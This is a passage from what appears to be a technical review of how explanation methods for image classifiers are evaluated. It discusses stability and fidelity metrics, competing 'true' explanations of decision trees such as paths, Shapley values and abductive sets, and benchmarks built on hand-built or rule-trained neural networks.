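The expected score of 0 also depends on the assumption that correct explanations are stable, which isn't always true. In the two-pixel tree with B white, raising A from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the correct map by 0.56. The tree outputs 1 in both cases but reaches it by different paths, and each map correctly shows the path taken. Yeh and colleagues similarly point out that an explanation may be sensitive because the model is.

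If the noise had changed some of the tree's paths, the correct score would have been above 0. It would have equaled the distance between the path maps, which is what the metrics calculate. Unlike fidelity, stability can be measured without knowing the true explanation, by running the explainer on two similar images and comparing the maps. The measurement can still go wrong because of the choice of noise, the number of copies or the scaling of the result.

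Making a map more stable can even make it less correct. One way to stabilize a map is to average the maps of many noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Suppose B is white in two images, and A is 0.45 in the first and 0.55 in the second. Averaging their path maps over noise of up to 0.2 reduces the distance between the two maps from 0.56 to 0.14. But the averaged map for the second image gives B a weight of 0.19, although the tree never tested B for that image.

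On neural networks, averaging often seems to improve both stability and fidelity. When Yeh and colleagues applied it to plain gradients for handwritten digits, MAX-Sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. They also proved that averaging lowers infidelity under certain conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the conflict is between fidelity at one input and average fidelity over nearby inputs. This fits the tree well, since the path describes what the tree did for one image, while the averaged map describes what it does for similar images.

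### What random noise should score

The expected score of 1 in the second test seems to come from reversing a scale. In their general description of the method, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use 1 for perfect stability and 0 for none. The best score on the two metrics is 0, so the team expected noise to score 1. However, these metrics measure a distance with no upper limit, so 1 isn't the worst possible score.

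The distance between two noise maps is easy to calculate. If the program draws new noise for each copy of a 128 by 128 image, the difference at each pixel has a variance of 2, and the distance between the maps is about

√(2 × 16,384) ≈ 181

If the program instead used the same noise map for every copy, the distance would be exactly 0. The published formulas therefore give either 181 or 0, not the reported 0.011.

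The most likely explanation is that the software divided the distance by the size of the image. Hedström and colleagues, who used Quantus, include this division in their formula for MAX-Sensitivity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used Quantus for their fidelity study and may well have used it again here. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and is typically about 128, the size of an image is about 128 × √16,384 = 16,384. Dividing 181 by this gives 0.011, the same as the reported score.

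New noise for each copy would also explain why the two metrics gave almost the same result. With so many pixels, the distances hardly vary, and the largest of 200 distances would be only about 184. The arithmetic fits rather well, but the paper doesn't say how the team scaled the scores or whether it redrew the noise. The team's released code should settle both questions.

Other ways of scaling would give the same noise very different scores:

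| Scaling | Score for redrawn noise |
|---|---|
| None, as in the published formulas | 181 |
| Divide by the size of the image, brightness 0 to 255 | 0.011 |
| Divide by the size of the image, brightness 0 to 1 | 2.8 |
| Divide by the size of the original map, as in Captum | 1.41 |
| Give every map a size of 1, then divide by the size of the added noise, as in *FRInGe* | 0.96 |

The last score is close to 1 only by coincidence. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels it would be 0.55.

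The tree study's score of 0.011 for random noise looks good only when compared with scores from a different setup. In Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started*, plain gradients score 0.39 and Integrated Gradients 0.25 on handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. Comparing these figures directly with the tree study would make random noise seem more than 20 times as stable as either explainer. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that MAX-Sensitivity is hard to compare across explainers because their maps can differ in size.

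Dividing by the size of the image would also make the first test almost meaningless, because the tree's maps could change completely in every copy and still pass. Each test on a path adds less than 1 to the map, so even if two maps with 16 dots each had no pixel in common, the distance between them would be less than 5.7. Dividing that by 16,384 gives less than 0.0004, which rounds to 0.000.

In the study, the metrics correctly gave noise a worse score than the tree's maps, but this isn't good evidence for the metrics either. A noise map has a size of about 128, while a path map with 16 dots has a size of less than 4, and the larger map would tend to get the worse score even if both were equally unstable.

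### The team's explanation of the failure

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give a different reason for the low scores on noise. They say the metrics hide the instability by counting only altered images whose prediction is close to the original prediction. But their formulas limit the distance between the inputs and don't include the prediction.

A related metric, Xplique's *Average Stability*, does have a condition of this kind. Its documentation quotes Bhatt and colleagues' requirement that explanations be close when the inputs are close and the model's outputs are similar. Quantus also has a setting that returns no score when the prediction changes, but it is off by default.

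Even with this condition, noise wouldn't look stable. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time, so the metric would discard 81% of the copies. But the program draws the maps independently of the predictions, so the remaining copies' maps would still be about 181 away from the original map.

The team accepts that its tests can rule out a metric but can't show that it will work on real models, the same limit Akhavan Rahnama noted for explainers. But ruling out a metric requires the correct expected score. When results are less clear, the team suggests checking whether the expected score lies within a confidence interval around the measured average, which doesn't help if the expected score is wrong.

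A fairer negative control would use incorrect maps of the same size as the correct ones, and a metric should fail if it scores both kinds of map alike. For each noisy copy, a researcher could move the weights of the tree's path map to randomly chosen pixels and divide the distance by the size of the original map. The shuffled maps should score about 1.41, and the real path maps should score 0 whenever the noise leaves the path unchanged.

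## Whether a decision tree has one true explanation

The tests of fidelity and stability metrics take a tree's weighted path as the true explanation of its output. But one output can have several exact explanations that disagree, even in a model as simple as the two-pixel tree. The table gives six of them for two images. Pixel A is black in the first image and white in the second, and pixel B is white in both. The tree outputs 1 for both images.

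| Explanation | A black, B white | Both white | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | A and B | A | Which pixels did the tree test? |
| Impurity weights, as shares | A 0.2, B 0.8 | A 1, B 0 | How much did each test change the mix of training labels? |
| Smallest sufficient set | B | A, or B | Which pixels guarantee the output by themselves? |
| Change in average output along the path | A −0.25, B +0.5 | A +0.25, B 0 | How far did each test move the expected output? |
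| Shapley values against the training data | A −0.125, B +0.375 | A +0.125, B +0.125 | How far does knowing each pixel move the expected output, averaged over all orders? |
| Shapley values against a black image | A 0, B 1 | A 0.5, B 0.5 | How much of the rise from a black image's output belongs to each pixel? |

All of these figures are exact, so approximation error can't explain the disagreements. Depending on the row, A in the first image is a pixel the tree tested, one the output didn't need, or one that counted against the output. In the second image, the tree never tests B, yet both Shapley calculations give B as much credit as A.

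### Pixels that the output did not need

When A is black and B is white, the tree tests both pixels, but the white B alone guarantees an output of 1. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a feature like A redundant. They prefer an "abductive explanation", which is a set of features whose current values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed.

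For the image with both pixels white, {A} and {B} each meet the conditions, so even this strict definition can give more than one answer. A contrastive explanation is instead the smallest set of features whose change could alter the output. That set is {B} for the first image and {A, B} for the second, where both pixels have to turn black before the output changes.

The team's earlier *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a quick test for redundant features. The program lets one feature on the path take any value and checks whether the input could then reach a leaf with a different output. In the first image, the only leaf with output 0 requires B to be black. B is white, so letting A vary can't change the output, and the program can drop A. If it lets B vary instead, the image can reach that leaf, so B has to stay.

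Better training wouldn't remove the problem. The two-pixel tree outputs 1 if either pixel is white. Izza and colleagues prove that when the output is 1 if any of m pixels is white, every exact tree has a path that tests all m pixels, even though the last pixel tested is white and guarantees the output by itself. With 100 pixels, that path would be 100 times as long as the abductive explanation.

Izza and colleagues also measured redundancy on 67 public datasets with two tree-building programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in Interpretable AI's trees, which they limited to a depth of 6, and 46.9% in ITI's trees. The ITI figure is hard to check because the printed table for ITI repeats the numbers for Interpretable AI. All 24 example trees they took from textbooks and papers also had redundant paths. A path can also have many abductive explanations.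 One path of length 10, in a tree for the coil2000 dataset, had 39, each with two to four features.

These rates probably overstate the problem for the image trees in the metric tests. A test is redundant only if letting its pixel vary can't lead to a different output, which is less likely when the tree has many possible outputs. The labels in the image collections can take up to 27 values. With Interpretable AI, only 1% of paths were redundant on a dataset with 26 letters as labels, and none were on a dataset with ten digits. Other factors matter too, since only 5% of paths were redundant on a banking dataset with two classes.

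Izza and colleagues shorten the path but still use it to decide which features an explanation can include. For the image with both pixels white, they would keep {A} and leave out {B}, because B is not on the path. They say that a sufficient set from outside the path gives little insight into why inputs on that path get their output.

### Averages along the path and over every order

Another approach is to follow the average output over the training images that reach each node. At the root of the two-pixel tree it is 0.75, since three quarters of the training images have label 1. It falls to 0.5 at the branch where A is black, then rises to 1 at the next branch, where B is white. The changes are −0.25 for A and +0.5 for B, which add up to 0.25, the total change from 0.75 to 1.

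This is an unpublished method by Saabas, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compare with Shapley values. The Saabas method uses only the order in which the tree tests the features, while a Shapley value averages over every order. If B comes first, a white B raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and A then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

A: ½ × (−0.25) + ½ × 0 = −0.125

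B: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = +0.375

The order with B first gives the same explanation that the Saabas method would give for a tree that tests B first. That tree would have the same output as the actual tree for every image. The Shapley values are therefore the average of the Saabas explanations for the actual tree and this hypothetical one. Lundberg and colleagues prove more generally that, for features with two values, the Saabas values over an infinite collection of fully grown random trees equal the Shapley values.

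The Shapley calculation against a black image uses that one image, whose output is 0, instead of the average over training images. In the first image, A is already black, so it gets 0 and B gets the full increase from 0 to 1. In the second, A and B each get one half, as in the earlier comparison with LIME.

Using a single order can produce strange results. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small trees that give a patient's risk of disease. In the first, the risk is 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The second adds 10 to the risk whenever there is a cough, which makes the cough more important and moves it to the root. For a patient with both symptoms, the values are:

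| Tree | Saabas: fever | Saabas: cough | Shapley: fever | Shapley: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms needed | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Extra 10 for a cough | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The model now depends more on the cough, but the cough's Saabas value falls from 40 to 25. Lundberg and colleagues call a method consistent if this can't happen. Shapley values are the only attributions of their type that are consistent, add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and give zero to a feature that never affects the expected output. Before Lundberg and colleagues' work, calculating Shapley values was impractical for large trees because it meant going through every subset of features. The number of steps in their algorithm grows only with the number of leaves times the square of the depth.

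They also asked people to divide the credit. Thirty-four participants saw the first tree and split a rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the fever and the cough. The most common answer was an even split. Fewer gave more to the fever, which the tree tested first, and fewer still gave more to the cough, as the Saabas method does. In the 2019 study, another 33 people explained 12 cases from four small trees, one of which represented "or". The Shapley methods matched the consensus in all 12, while the Saabas method differed clearly in several. These studies are good evidence of what people consider a fair division of credit, but they can't show which pixels a tree tested.

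### Credit for a pixel the tree never tested

A pixel can have a nonzero Shapley value even if the tree neither tested nor needed it. If A is white and B is black, the tree stops after testing A, and a white A guarantees the output. With the training data as the baseline, B still gets a Shapley value of −0.125, because knowing only that B is black lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, regard this kind of result as a basic flaw. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no abductive explanation. Their main example is a tree with four binary features. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees that output, and changing any one of them would alter it. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but it gets the largest Shapley value. The path for this input tests all four features, including feature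 1.

Two companion papers from 2023 extend the argument. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives examples in which a relevant feature gets a value of 0 while an irrelevant one gets a higher value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Both papers use exact Shapley values, so more computing power would not fix the problem.

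*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, and rejects it. The paper questions whether Shapley values could have any meaning that wouldn't mislead people who rely on them. It also points out that, according to an influential account from 2010, any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, which isn't true in the paper's own examples.

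The objection seems stronger than this answer allows, because "no influence" can mean two things. When A is white, B can't change the output for this image, but B does affect the average output when A is unknown. The mathematical condition behind the promise covers both cases, so the examples refute only a loose reading of it. The choice of reference also matters for this tree, since B gets exactly 0 against a black image. The criticism is still a good reason not to read a Shapley value as describing what this particular output needed.

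The choice of calculation matters more for images because neighbouring pixels often match. In the earlier example, pixel C always matches A in the training images, and the tree might never test C. For an image with A and C white and B black, averaging over the training images that match on C then gives A and C equal credit, 0.167 each, because knowing one reveals the other. Tree SHAP, the algorithm from Lundberg and colleagues, normally estimates these averages by following the tree's branches, so it would give A 0.375 and C nothing. In a real image collection, nearly every pixel has neighbours like C, so two programs that both report "Shapley values" could draw quite different maps for the same tree.

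### Impurity weights depend on the training data

The maps in the metric tests use impurity weights, which resemble Saabas values because both follow only the order in which the tree tests features. Lundberg and colleagues show the same inconsistency in the usual importance score for a whole tree, which is the total fall in impurity at each feature's tests. The weights on a single path also have this inconsistency. In the fever example, with equal numbers of training patients in all four groups, the Gini weight of the cough falls from 0.5 to 0.125 when the model starts to depend on it more.

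The order of the tests also gives more weight to those near the leaves. When A and B are both black, the two pixels contribute equally to the output of 0, and each has a Shapley value of −0.375. The impurity shares are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B only because the tree tests A first. The imbalance grows with the length of the path. For example, a tree might output 1 only if ten independent pixels are all white, with each pixel white in half of the training images. When all ten are white, the first test gets a weight of about 0.002 and the last gets 0.5, although every pixel is equally necessary.

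The weights can also change without any change in the tree. Suppose B is white in only 10% of the training images instead of half, while A stays evenly split. The training program would still test A first and build the same tree. But the Gini impurity along the path for A black and B white would now be 0.495, then 0.18, then 0. The weights are 0.315 for A and 0.18 for B, so A becomes the brighter dot on the map:

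| Share of training images with B white | A's share of the weight | B's share of the weight | Faithfulness Estimate, black replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The image and the tree's response to every altered version of it are unchanged. The Faithfulness Estimate compares the map with those responses, and its score for the "correct" map falls by more than half. The score falls because the weights describe the labels of the training images at each test, while the metric, which is no less accurate than before, measures how the output responds when pixels change.

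This weakens the team's conclusion from the low scores on its path maps. Even a metric that measured the tree's responses perfectly would disagree with impurity weights, by an amount that depends partly on the training set. Giving every pixel on the path the same weight would remove this dependence, but the map would no longer rank those pixels by importance.

### What fidelity leaves open

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that we should expect fidelity criteria to disagree. A faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but we can check its accuracy only if it makes a definite claim. A map with a bright dot at A doesn't specify whether the output depends on A, whether A is enough to support the output, or whether changing A would move the output by a certain amount.

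They break each criterion into three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one score.

They rewrite eight criteria in this form, including Infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The criteria must therefore differ in what they measure, not in how well they measure it. The conclusion that current metrics are too unreliable for real use, which the tree study also reached, would then be misplaced. A user should ask which criterion suits the purpose of the explanation.

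Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the "principal reasons". Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either one of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. The Shapley ranking is therefore a poor choice if the notice should help applicants find errors in their records, though it is easier to defend if the aim is to divide responsibility for the score.

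Whether the path is enough of an explanation can also depend on the purpose. A lender's tree might refuse anyone with a low income and check credit history only for the others. It would then refuse an applicant with a low income and a poor credit history without checking the credit history. Under US guidance, the reasons given should relate only to factors "actually scored". Read literally, this favours a notice based on the path, which would name only income. The applicant could then raise their income, apply again and be refused for their credit history. A notice that named both problems would be more useful, but it would list a factor that the tree did not use.

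The framework doesn't quite cover the tree tests, because all eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's outputs at the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation, and treat this as a dispute about what accuracy means. Using a tree's path as the true explanation assumes the rival view. The tree study therefore used one idea of fidelity to grade metrics built on another. This mismatch is deeper than a disagreement over which altered inputs to use.

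The definition of "model" is also unsettled. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, say that an evaluation should allow the best explanation to change when the model changes, and they define a model as a mapping from inputs to outputs. By that definition, the tree that tests A first and the tree that tests B first are the same model, so there would be no reason to explain them differently. Their measure is how well the features marked as important predict the model's outputs across real data. When both pixels are white, A and B do equally well on this measure, because every training image with either pixel white gets an output of 1.

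### Whether a metric can find the pixels a tree tested

There is a good argument for the tree test even without importance weights. Which pixels the tree tested to reach its output is a fact that does not depend on Shapley values or impurity. A metric meant to measure fidelity should at least rank those pixels above the ones the tree did not test.

The image with both pixels white is a hard case for this argument, because A is on the path and B isn't. Two of the criteria in Shanklin and colleagues' list work on sets of marked pixels. Comprehensiveness removes the marked pixels and rewards a large drop in output. Sufficiency keeps only the marked pixels and rewards a small drop. With black as the replacement value, the results are:

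| Marked pixels | Drop when they are removed (higher is better) | Drop when only they are kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, the path | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| One of the other fourteen | 0 | 1 |

Neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency ranks pixel A above pixel B. Comprehensiveness doesn't distinguish A from a pixel that has no effect on any image, and it gives a better score to the map that adds the untested pixel B. Sufficiency does rank A above the other fourteen pixels.

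A metric that uses only the model's outputs cannot correctly break the tie between A and B. The tree that tests B first gives the same output as the tree that tests A first for every possible image, so such a metric must give any map the same score for both trees. But the path is A in one tree and B in the other, so a metric that correctly scored A higher for the tree that tests A first would be wrong for the other tree. To be correct for both, a metric would have to use the tree's internal structure.

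A weaker form of the argument still holds. Changing one untested pixel can never alter a tree's output, because every test on the path still has the same result. A metric that changes one pixel at a time and ranks pixels by how much the output changes should therefore never rank an untested pixel above a tested one. At worst the two tie, as A and B do when both are white.

Ties may be fairly rare in the image trees if the trees memorised their training images. In that case, if zero, one or two of each shape are equally likely, pushing a pixel on the path across its threshold would change the output about 83% of the time when the label formula uses raw counts, and about 96% when it uses halved counts. A researcher would have to try both black and white as replacements, because each can reveal only some of the tests.

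This would be a fairer test for the Faithfulness Estimate, which changes pixels one at a time, than for the other three metrics, which can change many at once. When A and B are both white, blacking them out together changes the output, and B is just as responsible as A. A metric that gives B some credit for this describes the tree's behaviour correctly, even though the tree never tested B for the original image.

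## Tests with known explanations for neural networks

A decision tree can test LIME and SHAP, but not gradient methods, which need a smooth output, or class activation maps, which need convolutional layers. On the two-pixel tree with A black and B white, for example, Integrated Gradients would raise B from black to white in small steps and add up the output's slope at each step. The output jumps from 0 to 1 as B passes 0.5 and is flat everywhere else, so every slope would be zero and the saliency map would be blank, although its values should add up to 1.

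Most of the explainers that researchers test cannot be used with a decision tree. In February 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed 16 image benchmarks that come with known explanations. Explainers for already trained models appear 121 times in their list. Seventy of these entries are backpropagation methods, which pass information from the output back through the network to the input, and 25 are class activation maps. Only 25 are methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP, so a tree could replace the network in about a fifth of these tests at most.

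To test the others, researchers need a neural network with a known explanation. They have either built one by hand or trained one on images whose labels follow a known rule.

### Networks built by hand

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) chose every weight of a small convolutional network themselves. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at a conference in August 2026, offers the same kind of test with either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates how they relate.

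In the 2023 version, an image is a grid of 3 by 3 cells, and each cell can hold a "concept", a coloured pattern made of up to four parts. The first layer detects the parts, the next three combine them into concepts, and the last three choose a class according to which cells contain the concept. All the combining uses three operations:

x AND y = clip(x + y − 1)

x OR y = clip(x + y)

NOT x = clip(1 − x)

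Here "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. One class requires the concept in a particular cell, another requires it in exactly one of two cells, and a third requires that four cells not contain it.

To find the correct explanation, the team starts at the class score and works backwards. AND and NOT pass their full influence to each input, while OR divides it between the inputs that are active. At the first layer, for a concept that counts in favour of the class,

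contribution of a pixel = influence of its detector × weight × brightness

The two-pixel example would be a single OR in this system, clip(A + B), which gives the same output as the tree for every black and white image. The backward rule gives A and B one half each when both pixels are white, and gives B everything when only B is white. These are the Shapley values against a black image, and they differ from the tree's path. For an AND of two white pixels, the rule would give each pixel 1, while the Shapley values would be one half each. Knowing every weight therefore doesn't determine how to divide the credit, so the team had to choose a rule, as in the tree studies.

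The choice to multiply each weight by the pixel's brightness probably affected the ranking of explainers, because Gradient × Input does the same, as does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline wherever the model is linear. These two methods came first among 14 explainers. The table shows some of the results. "Correctness" combines how accurate the values are on the pixels that matter with how little of the map falls elsewhere, ignoring signs. Insertion is a fidelity metric that adds pixels back in order of importance and measures the rise in class probability. Higher is better in every column.

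| Explainer | Correctness | Share of top pixels that are right | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

RISE covers random parts of the image many times and gives higher scores to the parts that were visible when the output was high. Insertion ranks it above Integrated Gradients, although its top pixels were the least accurate of all 14 explainers. Brandt and colleagues noticed that the RISE maps seemed offset and could not say why. But adding a constant to a map wouldn't affect the last two columns, which depend only on the order of the pixels. Perhaps RISE marked broad patches that contained the right pixels and many of their neighbours.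 Either way, a fidelity metric scored a worse map higher, as plain removal did with the noisy Grad-CAM maps in the F-Fidelity study.

### Four errors on hand-built networks

The BEAM study reports four findings, and the 2023 study helps to explain them.

Explainers are not equally accurate for pixels that raise the class score and pixels that lower it. In a 2023 test, Guided Backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that raised the score and 0.44 for pixels that lowered it. SmoothGrad's figures were 0.70 and 0.47.

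The second is that explainers highlight every instance of a concept, even when only some of them affect the classification. Suppose a class requires a pattern in the top left cell, and the image also has that pattern in two other cells. The later layers discard the two extra copies, but Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer, which detects all three, so the map highlights all three. A doctor looking at such a map of a scan could mistakenly think that a spot contributed to the network's decision when it did not.

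Explainers also got non-linear relationships wrong. One class in the 2023 network requires a concept in exactly one of two cells, so the empty cell matters as much as the full one. Brandt and colleagues argue that the map should mark both. Only three of the 14 explainers marked both, even partially: LIME, KernelSHAP and DeconvNet, an early backpropagation method.

The last finding is that explainers don't show when an image belongs to a class because something is absent. For example, NOT A is computed as clip(1 − A), which is 1 when A is black, but multiplying the slope by A's brightness gives A an attribution of 0. Integrated Gradients also gives 0 if its baseline is black, because A doesn't change between the baseline and the image.

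This last failure depends partly on which image is used for comparison. NOT A also outputs 1 for a black image, so A contributed nothing relative to black. Relative to a white image, for which the output is 0, A would get full credit. The finding still matters in practice, even if the explainer made no error, because a user who sees a blank map learns nothing about why the network chose the class.

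### Networks trained on a known rule

Nobody uses networks with hand-picked weights in practice. The alternative is to train a network in the usual way on images whose labels follow a rule, and treat the rule as the correct explanation.

*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, by the same team as the tree study, tested explanations of neural networks using the same circles, squares and crosses. The team put the shapes on three kinds of background: black and white stripes, a single wood texture, and the 5,640 textures they later used for the trees. They trained a convolutional network on each collection, and its predictions were nearly perfect. Then they compared the maps from 13 explainers with maps based on the positions and weights of the shapes.

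They used two measures, both of which treat a map as a fixed amount of importance spread over the pixels. The similarity metric, MIN, adds up the overlap:

MIN = sum over all pixels of the smaller of the two maps' values

MIN is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance, so it is 0 for identical maps. If a map marks only the pixel next to the correct one, MIN is 0, but EMD is small because the importance has to move just one pixel.

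| Explainer | Stripes: EMD | Stripes: MIN | Many textures: EMD | Many textures: MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| SHAP | 0.442 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.394 | 0.015 |
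| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.302 | 0.039 |

LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, propagates the output score back through the network layer by layer and keeps the total constant. The backpropagation methods other than SmoothGrad had the five best EMD scores on every collection. The team concluded that these methods have the highest fidelity. The MIN scores support this for the two textured collections but not for the stripes, where Grad-CAM came second and two related methods came fourth and fifth. The team attributed the low MIN scores to faint noise in the backpropagation maps.

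They explain the other methods' results by arguing that covering parts of an image creates unfamiliar inputs, and that enlarging a small grid of activity to the size of the image shifts the highlighted area in a class activation map. RISE improved greatly when the backgrounds varied, with its EMD falling from 0.913 to 0.302. The team suspects that a network trained on thousands of textures learns to ignore the background, and is then less disturbed by a covered patch. In the tree study, by contrast, most fidelity metrics did worse on these textures than on plain black. The two results may well be compatible, because a tree that has memorised its training images does not become less sensitive to covered patches in this way.

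### When the network learns another rule

A network can predict the label without following the rule that produced it. For example, it might tell squares from circles by their corners alone. If an image contains one square of 20 by 20 pixels and the network uses only a 3 by 3 patch at each corner, a perfect explainer would mark those 36 pixels. The correct map according to the rule covers all 400 pixels of the square, so MIN would be 36/400, or 0.09. If the network used the outline, which has 76 pixels, a perfect explainer would get 0.19.

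The best MIN scores in the comparison were 0.099, 0.095 and 0.245 on the three collections. The explainers may be poor, or they may be very good and the networks may use only parts of the shapes. In the second case, a map that filled in the whole square would get a perfect score despite being wrong about the network. Akhavan Rahnama gives an example of this blame problem with a table of data. Under the rule, one feature doesn't matter for a certain group of points, but the trained network uses that feature to separate the group from its neighbours, so an explainer that reported this accurately would get a worse score.

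Researchers usually argue that an accurate network must have learned the rule. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trains networks that reach about 99% accuracy. It takes this accuracy as a sign that the networks classify by the shape rather than the background. This is reasonable, because the backgrounds shouldn't predict the shape. But high accuracy can't show which part of the shape a network uses, since a network that used only the corners could also reach 99%.

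In Decoy MNIST, one of the benchmarks in the 2026 review, a network can learn a different rule from the intended one. Each picture of a handwritten digit has an added grey patch, whose shade matches the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that had learned to rely on the patch would do badly on the test images. A faithful map would mark the patch, but the benchmark would count this as an error by the explainer because it treats the digit as the correct explanation.

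Taking the correct explanation from the trained network avoids much of this. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti did this by applying their part-removal method to a network trained on silhouettes of artificial birds, including birds with missing parts, so the altered images resembled its training data. If the network ignores the beak, the beak gets no importance. But the method still misses the importance of parts that can replace each other, and it can't show whether the network used only the tip of a wing.

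### Pixels that help without predicting the label

A network that learned the best possible rule might still use pixels that are labeled irrelevant in a benchmark. Suppose pixel P lies where a shape may appear, and pixel Q lies in the background. If the shape is present, it adds 1 to P. The lighting is dim or bright, and bright light adds 1 to both pixels. All four combinations of shape and lighting are equally common.

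| Shape | Light | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Dim | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Bright | 1 | 1 |
| Present | Dim | 1 | 0 |
| Present | Bright | 2 | 1 |

Q alone doesn't predict the shape, because the shape is present half the time whatever Q is. P alone gives the right answer in 75% of cases, since a value of 1 could mean either a shape in dim light or bright light with no shape. P − Q always gives the right answer. A feature like Q, which predicts nothing alone but lets a model remove noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a medical case, where a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region also uses activity in a second, unaffected region to cancel out noise.

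*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) presents a benchmark built around this problem. Its images have 64 by 64 pixels and show T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on one of three backgrounds: random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels alike, so a background pixel can help a model subtract the noise from a pixel in the shape. In some tasks the shapes stay in place, and in another they move and rotate. In the hardest task, the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign, meaning both are lighter or both are darker than the background. Clark and colleagues trained three kinds of model and tested 16 explainers, counting any importance assigned to pixels outside the shapes as an error.

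Most explainers did worse on smoothed noise than on random noise, as the team expected. No explainer was best overall, and networks that performed equally well could produce very different maps. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using any model, beat nearly all the explainers. The team warns that the shapes in that task stand out more than objects usually do. The result casts doubt on other benchmarks where the correct map is just the objects in the picture. Guided Backpropagation did very well in the texture comparison, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps look much like an edge detector's output. The texture comparison didn't include an edge detector, so it can't show how much of that success depended on the network.

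One measure in XAI-TRIS is the share of a map's importance that falls inside the shape. It handles the corner problem better than MIN, because a map of the corners alone would score 1. But a map that marked a part of the shape the network never used would also score 1.

XAI-TRIS's treatment of suppressors is harder to defend as a test of fidelity. A tree trained on P and Q would test P first and then, when P is 1, test Q. Because Q would then be on the path, a faithful explanation would have to include it, but XAI-TRIS would count it as a false positive. Clark and colleagues intend this, because they think users often expect a map to show features related to the label. Their concern is reasonable, since a doctor who saw the unaffected brain region highlighted might well conclude that it was diseased.

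The definition is also difficult to apply consistently. In the task with two shapes, neither shape's sign predicts the class on its own, and the same is true of Q. The benchmark still counts both shapes as important because they were included by design.

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a method that removes suppressors from an explanation. It first gets a weighted sum from an explainer such as LIME, then replaces each weight with a measure of how closely that feature varies with the sum across nearby training examples. For P − Q, the weights are 1 and −1. Q doesn't vary with P − Q, so it gets 0 and P gets all the importance. PatternLocal consistently beat other explainers on XAI-TRIS, which is not surprising because the method and the benchmark define importance in nearly the same way. But its map wouldn't show that the model depends on Q. If the sensor for Q broke and always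 returned 0, the model would detect a shape wherever the light was bright.

### Sixteen benchmarks and no agreed winner

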